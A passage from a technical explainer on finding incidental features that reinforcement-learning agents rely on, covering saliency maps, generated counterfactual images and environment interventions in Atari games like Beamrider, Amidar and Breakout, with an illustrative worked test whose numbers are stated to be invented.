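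They found something similar in Atari games. In Breakout, the ball was usually the most salient region, but in Seaquest, a submarine game, it was the score display. This is because Seaquest updates the displayed score as soon as the player earns a point, so the network can predict the reward from whether the digits have changed. Breakout updates it one step later, which is too late to help with the prediction.

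Removing the display had no effect on the Breakout network's predictions but made the Seaquest predictions much noisier, as the maps suggested. The effect on agents was harder to predict:

| Game and display | Return when trained on true reward | Return when trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest with score | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest without score | 934 | 540 |
| Breakout with score | 360.3 | 141.9 |
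| Breakout without score | 258.5 | 90.1 |

In Seaquest, agents trained on the learned reward earned 41% as much as those trained on the true reward when the display was present, and 58% as much when it was absent. The learned reward therefore did no worse relative to the true reward without the display, its most salient feature.

Part of the explanation is specific to reward functions. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes all the outputs but leaves the best policy the same, while a small change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes can alter it completely. This doesn't apply to an agent's policy, because its outputs determine its actions directly. Still, a saliency map of a policy measures only how the policy responds to a blur in a particular frame, not what it does when a feature moves or disappears, or whether the agent then gets less reward.

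### Searching many frames

Researchers usually make saliency maps for a few frames and then describe the strategy the maps seem to show. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias. They cite a 2020 survey by Atrey, Clary and Jensen in which only 7% of such claims had experimental support. A few frames may also miss a feature that affects the agent only occasionally. It is better to make maps for thousands of frames and use a program to choose which ones a person should inspect.

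A simple start is to measure how much saliency falls on regions that should not matter, such as the border, the scenery or the score. Large regions naturally collect more, so Lapuschkin and colleagues correct for area:

r = (saliency on region ÷ saliency in frame) × (area of frame ÷ area of region)

If a display covers 2% of the frame and receives 10% of the saliency, r is 5, meaning that its pixels are five times as salient as average. An examiner can calculate r for every frame and look first at the frames where it is highest.

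Saliency maps have highlighted incidental features in practice. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent to play the racing game Enduro, but it never reached human level. Its saliency map highlighted the distant mountains rather than the car it needed to avoid, presumably because the mountains helped it steer.

A high saliency value is only a reason to investigate, however. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an agent playing Video Pinball responded to small icons at the bottom of the screen. The icons count how often the ball has passed through a particular pipe, and the fourth pass earns an extra ball, so a good player would want to watch them. The useful clue was that the flippers had no weight in the agent's maps. The agent had learned to control the ball entirely by nudging the table.

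Beylier and colleagues extend this kind of measurement across training. As the agent learns, they repeatedly add up the saliency on each object over the same 50 frames, so any change must come from the network. This helps rule out a known fault of some saliency maps, which highlight sharp edges regardless of what the network has learned. The researchers also repeat their main results with other kinds of map and test the agents' behaviour, because they accept that saliency alone can't establish that a policy uses a feature.

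In one of their case studies, an agent controlled a simulated human body using vision and a sense of its own posture, and they used the method to diagnose overfitting to redundant sensory channels. For the Atari games, though, they measured only objects they had labelled as relevant to the task. To search for incidental features, an examiner would need to add at least one category for everything else on the screen.

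Clustering requires no list of regions. Lapuschkin and colleagues call their version spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It makes an LRP map for every image, shrinks the maps to a common size and links each one to the maps most similar to it. The links form a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds the number of links for each map, the program calculates the eigenvalues of

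L = D − W

Each separate group of maps produces one eigenvalue of 0. For example, six maps in two groups of three, with every pair linked within a group and no links between groups, have eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3. The jump after the second value indicates two groups. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the program looks for values near 0 followed by a jump. A person then inspects a few maps from each group.

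The researchers first applied SpRAy to an image classifier with a known fault. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its data carried a copyright tag, and the classifier used the tag to recognise horses. SpRAy separated the saliency maps for the horse photographs into four groups: two in which the tag was salient, one with jumping hurdles, and one with the horse and rider.

The researchers then used it to find a fault they did not know about in a different network. They had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at the edges. This often added plain blue bands to photographs of aeroplanes, and one group of maps highlighted the bands. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. When they filled the bands with random noise, the network's score for "aeroplane" fell sharply. Adding plain sky-blue bands to pictures of other things raised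 the score.

A simple average would probably have missed the bands too. Lapuschkin and colleagues had compared the saliency outside each object with that inside it, and for aeroplanes this network seemed to depend only weakly on the surroundings. Clustering can reveal a feature that matters in a minority of images, even when the average looks normal.

SpRAy has revealed less about agents. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to about 95 seconds of play in each of two games. In Breakout, one group of maps came from the period when the wall was mostly intact, and another from after the agent had tunnelled through it. The groups in Video Pinball also matched stages of play, and none pointed to an incidental feature. A single session is a small sample, but clustering may also be poorly suited to finding constant reliance. If a score display influenced every decision, it would appear in every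 map and not form a group of its own. Averaging the maps is therefore a better way to look for constant reliance, while clustering is better for occasional reliance, preferably within one stage of the game at a time.

### What a map cannot show

A saliency map identifies a place on the screen, but an object there has many properties. If a coin is salient, the agent may be responding to its colour, shape, position or presence. In Seaquest, the score display was salient, but the map did not show whether the network could read the digits or only detect that they had changed. The examiner has to vary each property separately to find out.

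Maps can also mislead when an agent has a memory. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. That may be right, but their method blurs only the current frame, and the agent could have used the ball's position remembered from earlier frames.

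Some features, such as the distance between two objects or an object's alignment with the pixel grid, don't occupy a region of the image that a map could highlight. The filter from the earlier example responds to a two-pixel bar only if the bar starts at an odd pixel. When it does, blurring the bar weakens the response, so the map highlights the bar, and an examiner would reasonably conclude that the network detects bars. When the bar is one pixel further along, the filter doesn't respond, so blurring has no effect and the map is blank. The two maps together would reveal the dependence on alignment, but only if the examiner thought to compare frames in which the bar is shifted by one pixel.

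Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could create a "false sense of security", because the methods can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to. The same caution applies to saliency maps of policies. A bright region that should not matter is a good reason to run an experiment, but a map that highlights only sensible objects does not show how the agent uses them.

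## Searching with generated inputs: the gridlines in Beamrider

Other methods generate altered screens instead of marking regions of the original, so the examiner can compare whole pictures and look for what changed and what didn't. Woods and colleagues used two such methods on their agent for Beamrider, a game in which the player steers a ship from side to side at the near end of a receding grid, shooting alien craft and avoiding obstacles.

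### Pictures that the agent encodes alike

The agent is a modified version of MuZero. An encoder network turns the screen into a latent code, a list of numbers from which the agent predicts rewards and chooses actions. The agent plans by predicting how this code will change after each action. MuZero's training doesn't require it to reconstruct the screen from the code, so the code can omit details that don't help predict rewards or choose actions.

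An ordinary autoencoder compresses a picture into a code and then rebuilds the picture, which means it keeps whatever is visually prominent. The strategically similar autoencoder (SSA) runs the other way. It starts with the agent's code, generates a picture, and passes that picture back through the agent's encoder. If E is the encoder, G the generator, z the code and v a list of extra random numbers, training aims for

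E(G(z, v)) ≈ z

Changing v should give a different picture with the same code. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from real frames, and the generator also learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Another training term rewards the generator for making pictures that differ from one another. The generator trains separately, so the agent does not change.

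Suppose a frame has an obstacle in column 3 and a gridline at height 5. If the code holds only the obstacle's column, the generator can draw the line at any height, but if it also holds the line's height, every picture must have the line at height 5. An illustration by Woods and colleagues shows two reconstructions of a scene. An obstacle and two enemy ships appear in both, which suggests that all three matter to the agent.

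A feature that varies is more informative than one that stays constant. The agent chooses its actions from the code alone, so two pictures with the same code lead to the same action probabilities. If the line moves and the code stays the same, the agent's choice can't depend on the line's position in that scene. This inference can fail when several things move at once. For example, a code that held only the difference between the line's position and another object's would stay the same if both positions rose by 1, although moving the line alone would change it. The codes also match only approximately, but the examiner can run the agent on each picture to check whether its choice is unchanged.

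### Small changes that favour another action

The second method, adversarial explanation, comes from image classification. A classifier usually has adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small to see that still change its answer. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, reasoned that if a network resisted such changes, only a visible change could alter its answer, and that change would explain the decision.

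Their training adds a penalty on the network's input gradients, which measure how fast each output changes as each input value changes:

L = (ψ / KN) Σₖ Σⱼ |∂yₖ/∂xⱼ|^q

N is the number of input values xⱼ, K is the number of outputs yₖ picked at random for that training step, and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. The exponent q was normally 2. If the network is roughly linear near a picture, the smallest change that raises an output by 1 is 1 divided by the length of the gradient. Reducing that length from 10 to 2 therefore raises the necessary change from 0.1 to 0.5.

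To make an explanation, a program changes the original picture to increase a chosen output. It repeatedly calculates which small change to the pixels would raise that output fastest and takes a step in that direction. When the total change exceeds a set size, the program shrinks it back to that size before continuing, so the final picture is a fixed distance from the original. For a photograph of a sandwich, increasing "donut" replaced a wrinkle in the bun with a hole, and increasing "sandwich" exposed more of the filling.

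The explanation applies to the resistant network, which may differ from the network the examiner wanted to understand. On a standard set of small photographs, the ordinary network was right 92.2% of the time and a highly resistant one 68.4%. Woods and colleagues used a weaker penalty for Beamrider, and the resistant agent scored almost as well as the ordinary one, averaging 9,135 points per episode compared with 9,274. Changing the resistant agent's policy by a given amount took a perturbation 1.81 times as large as it did for the ordinary agent.

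That improvement looks modest beside the earlier one. Woods, Chen and Teuscher used a measure that combines accuracy with resistance to perturbations, which rose about fifteenfold on the small photographs, from 0.0013 to 0.0197. The comparison is rough because Woods and colleagues have not calculated this measure for Beamrider, but some of the changes they display may still be closer to noise than to anything a player would recognise.

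They also adapted the method to an agent that plans. The penalty applies to a randomly chosen action or value output, a random number of steps into an imagined future. They lowered q to 1.25, which tends to concentrate the gradients on fewer pixels. When generating explanations, they added a term that keeps the picture closer to the original, so fewer pixels change and the result is easier to read.

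### Four scenes

Woods and colleagues applied both methods to four moments of play.

| Scene | Probability of left | Probability of right | Gridlines across the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle approaching from the left | 3% | 97% | Similar positions |
| Obstacle approaching from the right | 99.9% | 0.1% | Similar positions |
| No immediate threat | 52% | 48% | Varied widely |
| Obstacle not aligned with the gridlines | 98% | 2% | Varied |

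In the first scene, the gridlines stayed in nearly the same positions in all three reconstructions. Woods and colleagues call this a surprising reliance of "this particular model" on gridline positions, and an unknown unknown. They suggest that the agent could be relying on the gridlines because the obstacle was close to one. The fourth scene supports this explanation. The agent had to avoid an obstacle there too, but the obstacle was away from the gridlines, and their positions were free to vary. Danger alone therefore doesn't explain why the gridlines stayed in place in the first two scenes.

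The adversarial explanations for the first scene involved the obstacle. The change that favoured left removed it, and the change that favoured right put more obstacles in front of the ship. In the second scene, the change that favoured right made the object on the right look harmless and added an obstacle on the left. But the change that favoured left altered the "Sector" number, which shows how far the player has got through the game's 99 sectors. Woods and colleagues count this as another unknown unknown.

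They suggest that the Sector result might come from saturation, because the agent was already 99.9% likely to go left and the program had to make left even more likely. If a different sector number raised the score for left relative to right by 1, the probability of going left would rise from 99.9% to only 99.96%. In the third scene, the same change in score would raise it from 52% to 75%. But the explanations altered the sector information in the third scene too, especially the one for left, so saturation can't fully explain the result. The sector number is about as suspect as the gridlines, although it could be useful to a good player if the dangers differ between sectors.

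### Does the agent act on the gridlines?

The constant gridlines suggest that the code contains their position, but the agent's action may not depend on that part of the code. The toy network, for example, computed the floor type and gave it a weight of zero.

One reason the code might hold unused details is how the agent was trained. In an appendix, Woods and colleagues mention a loss borrowed from EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, that trains the agent to predict the next frame's code. Encoding a gridline that moves predictably could help with this prediction even if the line had no bearing on the action. However, this would presumably apply in every scene, and the lines were free to move in two of the four.

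The generator could also have kept the lines in place for reasons unrelated to the agent. Woods and colleagues found that it tended to rely on the code and make little use of the extra random numbers, which would make reconstructions look alike even in details the agent ignores. They added the reward for variety partly to correct this. The generator did move the lines in the third and fourth scenes, but it may have been less able to do so for frames with an obstacle near a line. The discriminator could also have discouraged moving the lines. If real frames with an obstacle in that position nearly always have the lines in the same place, a picture with the lines elsewhere would look fake, and the generator would learn to avoid it.

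Three reconstructions are also a small sample. Suppose a line could take four different positions and the generator chose among them at random. All three pictures would agree by luck one time in 16. That seems unlikely for a line chosen in advance, but the examiner is looking for any feature that stays constant. With ten irrelevant features that vary this way, the chance that at least one agrees across all three pictures is 48%. The chance that at least one does so in two separate scenes is about 4%, so luck is a weaker objection here than a systematic fault in the generator. Making several hundred reconstructions and measuring the line positions with a program would largely rule out luck.

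The agent may still rely on the gridlines even though the adversarial explanations for the first scene removed or added obstacles. The program searches for the most effective change of limited size, and moving gridlines changes many pixels. Shifting five lines, each 80 pixels wide, by one row would alter 800 pixels, while deleting an obstacle of 8 by 8 pixels would alter 64. The program could therefore delete the obstacle even if moving the lines would also have changed the action. Limiting the search to the pixels on and around the lines would give a fairer comparison.

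Woods and colleagues report no experiment, in the main text or the appendices, in which they moved only the gridlines. Such a test would redraw the lines at other positions with the obstacle fixed and record the action probabilities. The gridline result also concerns a single agent. The pattern across the four scenes makes the lines a plausible influence on the agent's actions when an obstacle is near one of them, but the reconstructions do not establish that the agent relies on them.

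### Counterfactual states

Other researchers generate a counterfactual state, a screen that would lead the agent to choose a different action but is as similar as possible to the original. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, built a generator for this purpose and tested it on Atari games.

They let a trained agent play for 25 million steps, with some random actions, and recorded each screen s with the agent's action probabilities. They then trained an encoder to summarise each screen in 16 numbers, E(s), meant to contain nothing about the agent's choice. To remove that information, they trained a second network to predict the action probabilities from E(s), and trained the encoder to make that prediction impossible. They also trained a generator to rebuild the screen from E(s) and the action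 probabilities together. Since E(s) no longer held anything that predicted the action, the generator had to use the probabilities to rebuild the parts of the screen that did.

To produce a counterfactual, the method has to choose new action probabilities. Setting the desired action to 100% could produce strange pictures, because the agent may never be that certain. Olson and colleagues instead took the 256 numbers in the agent's last hidden layer and compressed them to a point w₀ in a smoother space of 128 dimensions. Starting there, a program searches for the point w that minimises

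‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | w))

where a′ is the desired action. The first term keeps w close to the original, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. Raising the probability of a′ from 5% to 90%, for example, lowers the second term by 2.25, so the program would accept any squared distance below that. The method converts w back into action probabilities, and the generator combines these with the original E(s) to draw the new screen.

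In Q*bert, where the player hops between cubes and changes their colour, one such screen showed that the agent would have jumped up and left if the square on the upper right had already been yellow. In Seaquest, the agent would turn round and fire only if an enemy appeared on the left. Another Seaquest picture showed two submarines, which is impossible in the game, although the generator's training data had never included two.

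Small objects were also a problem, because a screen has so many background pixels that perfecting the background can reduce a generator's total error more than drawing a bullet does. Olson and colleagues ignored errors of up to about 2 brightness levels out of 255, which left more of the training signal for small objects. An examiner should still check that the generator can reproduce a thin line or a small icon before concluding anything from its absence from the generated images.

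They also built a Space Invaders agent with a known fault by hiding its own ship from it. The ship never moved in this agent's counterfactual states, and in a user study the images helped non-experts identify the faulty agent. A feature that stays fixed when the desired action changes probably has little to do with the agent's choice, whereas one that stays fixed in an SSA's pictures is probably part of the agent's code.

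The method's main weakness for detecting incidental reliance is that the generator learns from recorded play. The maze agent ignored the floor, but sand still predicted a left turn, so the encoder would have to drop the floor from E(s), and the generator would learn to fill it in from the action probabilities. To produce a screen on which the agent goes left, the generator would move the pill and also change the floor to sand. The examiner might then conclude that the floor influenced the agent, though changing it alone would have no effect. The procedure never passes the finished picture back to the agent, so she would have to do that herself, making each change separately.

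Retrieving a real screen avoids the problem of impossible pictures. Olson and colleagues tried this by searching 25 million recorded frames. Among the frames where the agent took a different action, they chose the one that produced internal activity in the agent closest to that produced by the current frame. The retrieved screens often differed from the current one in too many ways, with extra enemies or a new game. In one example from the faulty agent, the ship had moved in the retrieved screen, which hid the fault.

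### Later generators

Saulières counts only five methods that explain an agent's decision with a counterfactual state. Three use a generator trained against a discriminator, one makes predefined changes to the state, and one finds a sequence of actions that leads to the new state. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), by Huber, Demmler and colleagues, is one of the three that use a generator, and it treats the agent as a black box. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it builds on StarGAN, a network that translates pictures from one category to another, and uses the agent's actions as the categories. Saulières reproduces a comparison on one Ms. Pac-Man frame in which the earlier method by Olson and colleagues removed Ms. Pac-Man from the maze, while GANterfactual-RL moved her to a safe place on the left. The second picture is easier to interpret, but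 a method that learns from screens sorted by action can also pick up features that merely accompany the action.

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, stay closer to saliency maps. They object that blurring one patch at a time ignores the joint effect of several features and may produce inputs that make no physical sense. Their program, VisionMask, learns to draw a separate mask for each action. The agent should still choose that action when it sees only the region the mask selects, and should have no preference when it sees only the rest. On Seaquest frames set aside for testing, the agent chose the same action from the masked screen 99.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for masks based on the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.

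The examiner can then delete a highlighted object and run the agent again. In one *Super Mario Bros.* frame, deleting a dangerous plant changed the agent's action from moving left to jumping right. This tests the altered screen on the agent itself, an advantage over the generators that learn only from recorded play. But VisionMask can only remove things, so it would not show how the agent responds when a gridline moves by three pixels.

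*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) shows users what state would have led to another action. It adds a reverse model to DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict how its world changes. The user names the action she expected, and the reverse model works backwards from the state that action would have produced to a picture of the state that should have come before. Since the reverse model learns from stored experience, its picture may include scenery that usually goes with the action, much like the sand in the maze example. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alters the sequence of actions instead of the state, which can show how the agent might have done better but cannot reveal a dependence on something in the picture.

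Generators for image classifiers have advanced further. *FiRe* (2026) describes diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, as a major direction in this field because they have learned so much about what real images look like. Some methods start with an adversarial change and use a diffusion model to turn it into something recognisable. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) does this without a resistant network. For agents, that could remove the main inconvenience of adversarial explanations, which is having to train a special agent and explain that one instead. However, the method uses a visual explanation to choose which region to alter, so it could miss the same things that saliency maps miss. A diffusion model may also add realistic details that the network didn't need.

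*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) finds that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for agents only in simple environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games, so these tools are still unproven in complicated settings.

### Features that a saliency map would miss

Generated pictures can help with several kinds of feature that blurring handles badly.

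| Feature | Problem with blurring | What a generated picture could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A floor of uniform colour | Blurring leaves it unchanged | An adversarial explanation shifts the colour of the whole floor |
| A cue repeated around the screen | Blurring one copy leaves the others | An adversarial explanation alters all the copies together |
| An object that is absent | There is nothing to blur | An adversarial explanation or counterfactual state adds the object |
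| An object's position, as opposed to its shape | Both light up the same place | An adversarial explanation moves the object and keeps its shape |
| The distance between two objects | It has no region of its own | The objects move together across an SSA's reconstructions |

Woods and colleagues give an example of the fourth kind. Their agent was moving right to avoid an obstacle on its left. In the adversarial explanation for moving left, the obstacle had shifted to the right of the ship, and in the one for going straight, it had disappeared. A saliency map would probably have highlighted the obstacle, but it would not have shown that the obstacle's side of the screen mattered.

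Alignment with the pixel grid would be harder to notice. If an agent responded to an obstacle only when it started at an odd pixel, every SSA reconstruction might place the obstacle at an odd pixel, and a person looking at three pictures would see nothing strange. A program could find the pattern by measuring positions across hundreds of reconstructions, but only if it were written to check whether the positions were odd or even.

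One picture is also not enough when several features can each change the action. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a study of image classifiers, recommends making varied counterfactuals for each picture, ideally changing only one concept at a time. For the Beamrider agent, that would mean asking for another way to make it go left after the program had already removed the obstacle.

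A generator can miss features that unfold over time. The agents Olson and colleagues studied received the latest four frames, from which they could work out how fast things were moving, but the generator drew only the current frame. If such an agent's choice depended on how fast the background scrolled, no single generated frame could show a change in that speed.

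## Testing a suspected feature by changing the environment

Once a search has found a suspected feature, such as the gridlines in Beamrider, the examiner can change it and see whether the agent acts differently. Researchers often leave this step out. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of those claims had further experimental evidence. One concerned a Ms. Pac-Man agent that seemed to have memorised its route. When the researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, the agent went past without eating it.

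Other claims would be hard to test at all. One was that a Seaquest agent had misunderstood a diver as an enemy, and it isn't clear what experiment could show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues recommend a template that avoids the problem:

{concepts X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

In this form, a well-known claim about Breakout is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and as a result it moves the paddle to hit the ball there. For Beamrider, an examiner could write that the gridlines stay fixed in the reconstructions, so the agent has learned to locate obstacles by the nearest line, and as a result it dodges less reliably when the lines are elsewhere. The template is useful mainly because the examiner has to name a behavior she can observe, B.

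### Three classes of intervention

Atrey and colleagues classify changes to an image by what else they alter.

| Class | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | The pixels only | Adding noise that a person can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | The pixels and the game state, but not the concept under test | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | The pixels, the game state and the concept under test | Moving the player to a new position |

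In an environment intervention, the examiner edits the simulator's state, such as an object's coordinates, and the game then draws the screen as usual. This avoids a problem with most saliency methods, which use distortions such as blurring that can produce a screen the game would never draw.

An edit to the game state can still be a fat-hand intervention, one that changes more than the examiner intended. Whether an edit counts as one depends on the concept she wants to preserve. For example, if she moves an obstacle and the nearest gridline together by ten pixels, the obstacle is still beside a line. But the move may also take the obstacle from the ship's left to its right, which gives the agent a good reason to change direction.

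### Breakout and Amidar

Researchers normally can't edit the state of an Atari game during play. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) provides rewritten versions of Breakout, Space Invaders and a maze game called Amidar that anyone can pause, change the state of and resume. Atrey and colleagues used these versions for their case studies.

In a Breakout experiment, researchers started from a frame where the tunnel was salient and moved the whole wall of bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location.

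This experiment measured saliency, whereas Tosch and colleagues tested the agent's behaviour. For each brick in turn, they removed all the other bricks in its column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel, and recorded how long the agent took to make that hit. The median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent was very quick in one central column, somewhat slower in the column to its left and parts of the upper left, and slow nearly everywhere else. An agent that aimed at tunnels would presumably show a more symmetrical pattern, but this one sent the ball to the same few places whatever the board looked like. The two studies used agents trained with different algorithms, so their results support each other only loosely.

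In Amidar, the player collects points by covering every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. Saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent could have been using the score to tell how far along its usual route it was, much like the Sonic agent that trained on the scoreboard alone. Atrey and colleagues tested this by editing the score in four ways:

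- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- changing it to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

The results for each edit are averages over 50 runs of 1,000 steps. All four edits changed the reward, usually because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly harmed performance. The saliency of the score stayed close to its original level. The saliency maps had therefore pointed to a feature that did affect behaviour, but the amount of saliency barely indicated how badly the agent would do when that feature changed.

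To measure this, Atrey and colleagues correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For saliency maps made by hiding whole objects, the correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The team called all but one insignificant, though their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent. Successive steps of a game are not independent, so the p-values are probably too small and are less informative than the weak correlations themselves.

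The last case study concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed more salient when they were near the player. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation between distance and saliency (r = −0.275). When the researchers moved that enemy nearer or further away, the correlation almost vanished (r = −0.028). Something else that varied during play had presumably produced the original correlation.

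Again, this is little evidence about whether the agent avoids enemies. Tosch and colleagues tested this by changing how the enemies move. In training, the enemies followed fixed loops. The agent did well even when enemies started close by, but only because it used the jump button to get past them. Without jumps, it died quickly under every movement rule except the one from training. It seems to have memorised the enemies' paths more than it learned to avoid enemies.

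### ReCCoVER

Atrey and colleagues began each test with a claim about a particular feature. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) automates part of the process by altering many features in turn and searching for situations where the agent fails. The algorithm works on agents that receive a short list of named features instead of an image.

1. Find the critical states, where the agent's estimate of future reward is at least as high as in any state one action away. These tend to come just before a large reward.
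2. In each critical state, set one feature to a different value. This breaks its correlation with whatever normally determines it.
3. Keep only the altered states that were rare in the agent's recorded play. A state that occurred n times has a novelty of 1/√n, or 1 if it never occurred.
4. Train comparison policies that each see only some of the features.
5. Run the original policy and the comparison policies from each altered state for a few steps.
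6. Flag the state if the original policy does badly and a comparison policy does much better.

Gajcin and Dusparic set the novelty threshold at 0.9. A state that had occurred twice had a novelty of 0.71, so the algorithm kept only states that had occurred at most once.

The comparison policies are needed because altering the environment may make the task impossible. When Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball horizontally, it bounced from side to side forever and the agent scored nothing, but no other agent could have scored either. If a policy without access to a certain feature succeeds where the original fails, the task is possible, and the original policy's use of that feature is a likely cause of its failure.

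The first test was a taxi game on a 5 by 5 grid, in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Gajcin and Dusparic added a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination, then trained a policy with the destination scrambled so that it had to use the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states, made about nine altered environments for each, and flagged four. In all four, the taxi had reached one of the possible destinations and was about to drop off the passenger. When the researchers changed the destination, the policy failed, while a comparison policy that ignored the description did much better. ReCCoVER flagged no pick-up states, because the destination doesn't matter until the passenger is aboard.

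In the second test, the agent drove behind another car towards a traffic light. The researchers trained it to copy the car and ignore the light. ReCCoVER found two critical states and flagged one, where the light was red but the car in front drove on. In both tests, retraining the policy to use the suggested features in the flagged states removed all the flags.

These results show that the procedure can work, but Gajcin and Dusparic had planted both shortcuts and made the search fairly easy. The taxi game's five features give 32 possible subsets, and they trained comparison policies on four of them. In the traffic game, they used three of 64 subsets. Both selections included the subset that leaves out the shortcut. They also inspected the flagged cases by hand, and they describe the work as exploratory.

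ReCCoVER compares rewards over one to three steps, so it can miss reliance that changes the agent's route without making it fail. A comparison policy might also do better because its training went better. A flag from ReCCoVER is therefore a good reason to change only the suspected feature and measure the agent's choices directly.

### A worked gridline test

Here is how such a test could look for the Beamrider gridlines. All the numbers are invented.

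The examiner collects 200 states in which an obstacle approaches on the ship's left, close to a gridline. She makes three versions of each. One has the gridlines in their normal, aligned positions, one has them shifted by a few pixels, and one has the normal gridlines but an equally large change elsewhere on the screen. She also makes two versions without the obstacle. For each version, she records the agent's probability of moving right and averages it over the 200 states.

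| | Lines aligned | Lines shifted | Equal change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the left | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| No obstacle | 0.52 | 0.50 | – |

With the obstacle present, shifting the lines lowers the probability by 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The change elsewhere lowers it by only 0.02, so the agent isn't simply reacting to any disturbance of that size. Without the obstacle, shifting the lines lowers it by 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of the lines:

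(0.95 − 0.60) − (0.52 − 0.50) = 0.33

Comparing the effects of the obstacle gives the same number. The obstacle raises the probability of moving right by 0.95 − 0.52 = 0.43 when the lines are aligned, but by only 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 when they are shifted, a difference of 0.33. The lines have almost no influence on direction by themselves, but shifting them removes about three quarters of the agent's response to the obstacle. We'd expect this if the agent used the lines to recognise or locate the obstacle.

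The tiny effect without an obstacle isn't an artifact of measuring it in probabilities, because a probability near 0.5 changes easily. With the obstacle, shifting the lines cut the odds of moving right from 19:1 to 1.5:1. The same proportional cut without the obstacle would have lowered the probability from 0.52 to about 0.08, but it fell only to 0.50.

### A result that would clear the agent

If the top row had instead been 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, shifting the lines would have mattered no more than the change elsewhere. The examiner could then reasonably drop the suspicion for this agent in this kind of state, provided the test could have detected an effect.

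She can check this by moving the obstacle to the ship's right, which should sharply lower the probability of moving right. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. She should also try several shifts, because if the lines are 12 pixels apart, for example, a shift of 12 pixels produces almost the same picture. She should look at the 200 individual differences as well as their average, in case increases and decreases cancel.

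It helps to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, say 0.05. An estimate of 0.01 with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.03 would then indicate that the lines have no effect large enough to matter. The same estimate with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12 would be inconclusive.

A top row of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.62 would be inconclusive. The agent would respond about as much to an unrelated change as to the shifted lines, which would suggest that unfamiliar screens disrupt its behavior in general.

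### Single decisions and whole episodes

The worked test covers one decision at a time. An alternative is to shift the lines for a whole game and compare the scores. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the difference with a self-driving car at a junction. A road sign determines which of two equally long routes the car takes but does not affect the distance it travels.

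Testing single decisions is better for showing that an agent relies on a feature. In a whole game, the first altered action puts the agent in a new situation, and its later choices may differ because of that situation rather than the lines. Whole games are better for measuring how much the reliance harms performance, since small changes can have large effects. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested an agent on Amidar, a game in which the player fills in 88 line segments by crossing them. Filling in one segment before the game began put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level but cut its reward by about a factor of ten. In tests with one to four filled segments, the agent mostly stood still.

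Witty and colleagues also checked whether their altered games remained playable by training a new agent on each. The new agents earned 77% of the normal reward when some segments were already filled and 90% when the player started in a random place, so the original agent's collapse in those games did not happen because the task was impossible. With enemies removed, the new agent earned only 14%, so a poor score in that version is weak evidence about the original agent.

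If an agent receives the latest four frames, the examiner has to shift the lines in all four, or the lines will seem to jump. If the agent has a memory, the lines should be in their new positions from the start of the episode. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory, because the effects of one change could carry over into the next.

### Which states to test

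States from the agent's own play are a natural sample because they are the ones where it will have to act, but a skilled agent may rarely reach difficult states. For example, if it always dodges early, its games will contain few obstacles at close range, and the examiner will learn little about how it handles them.

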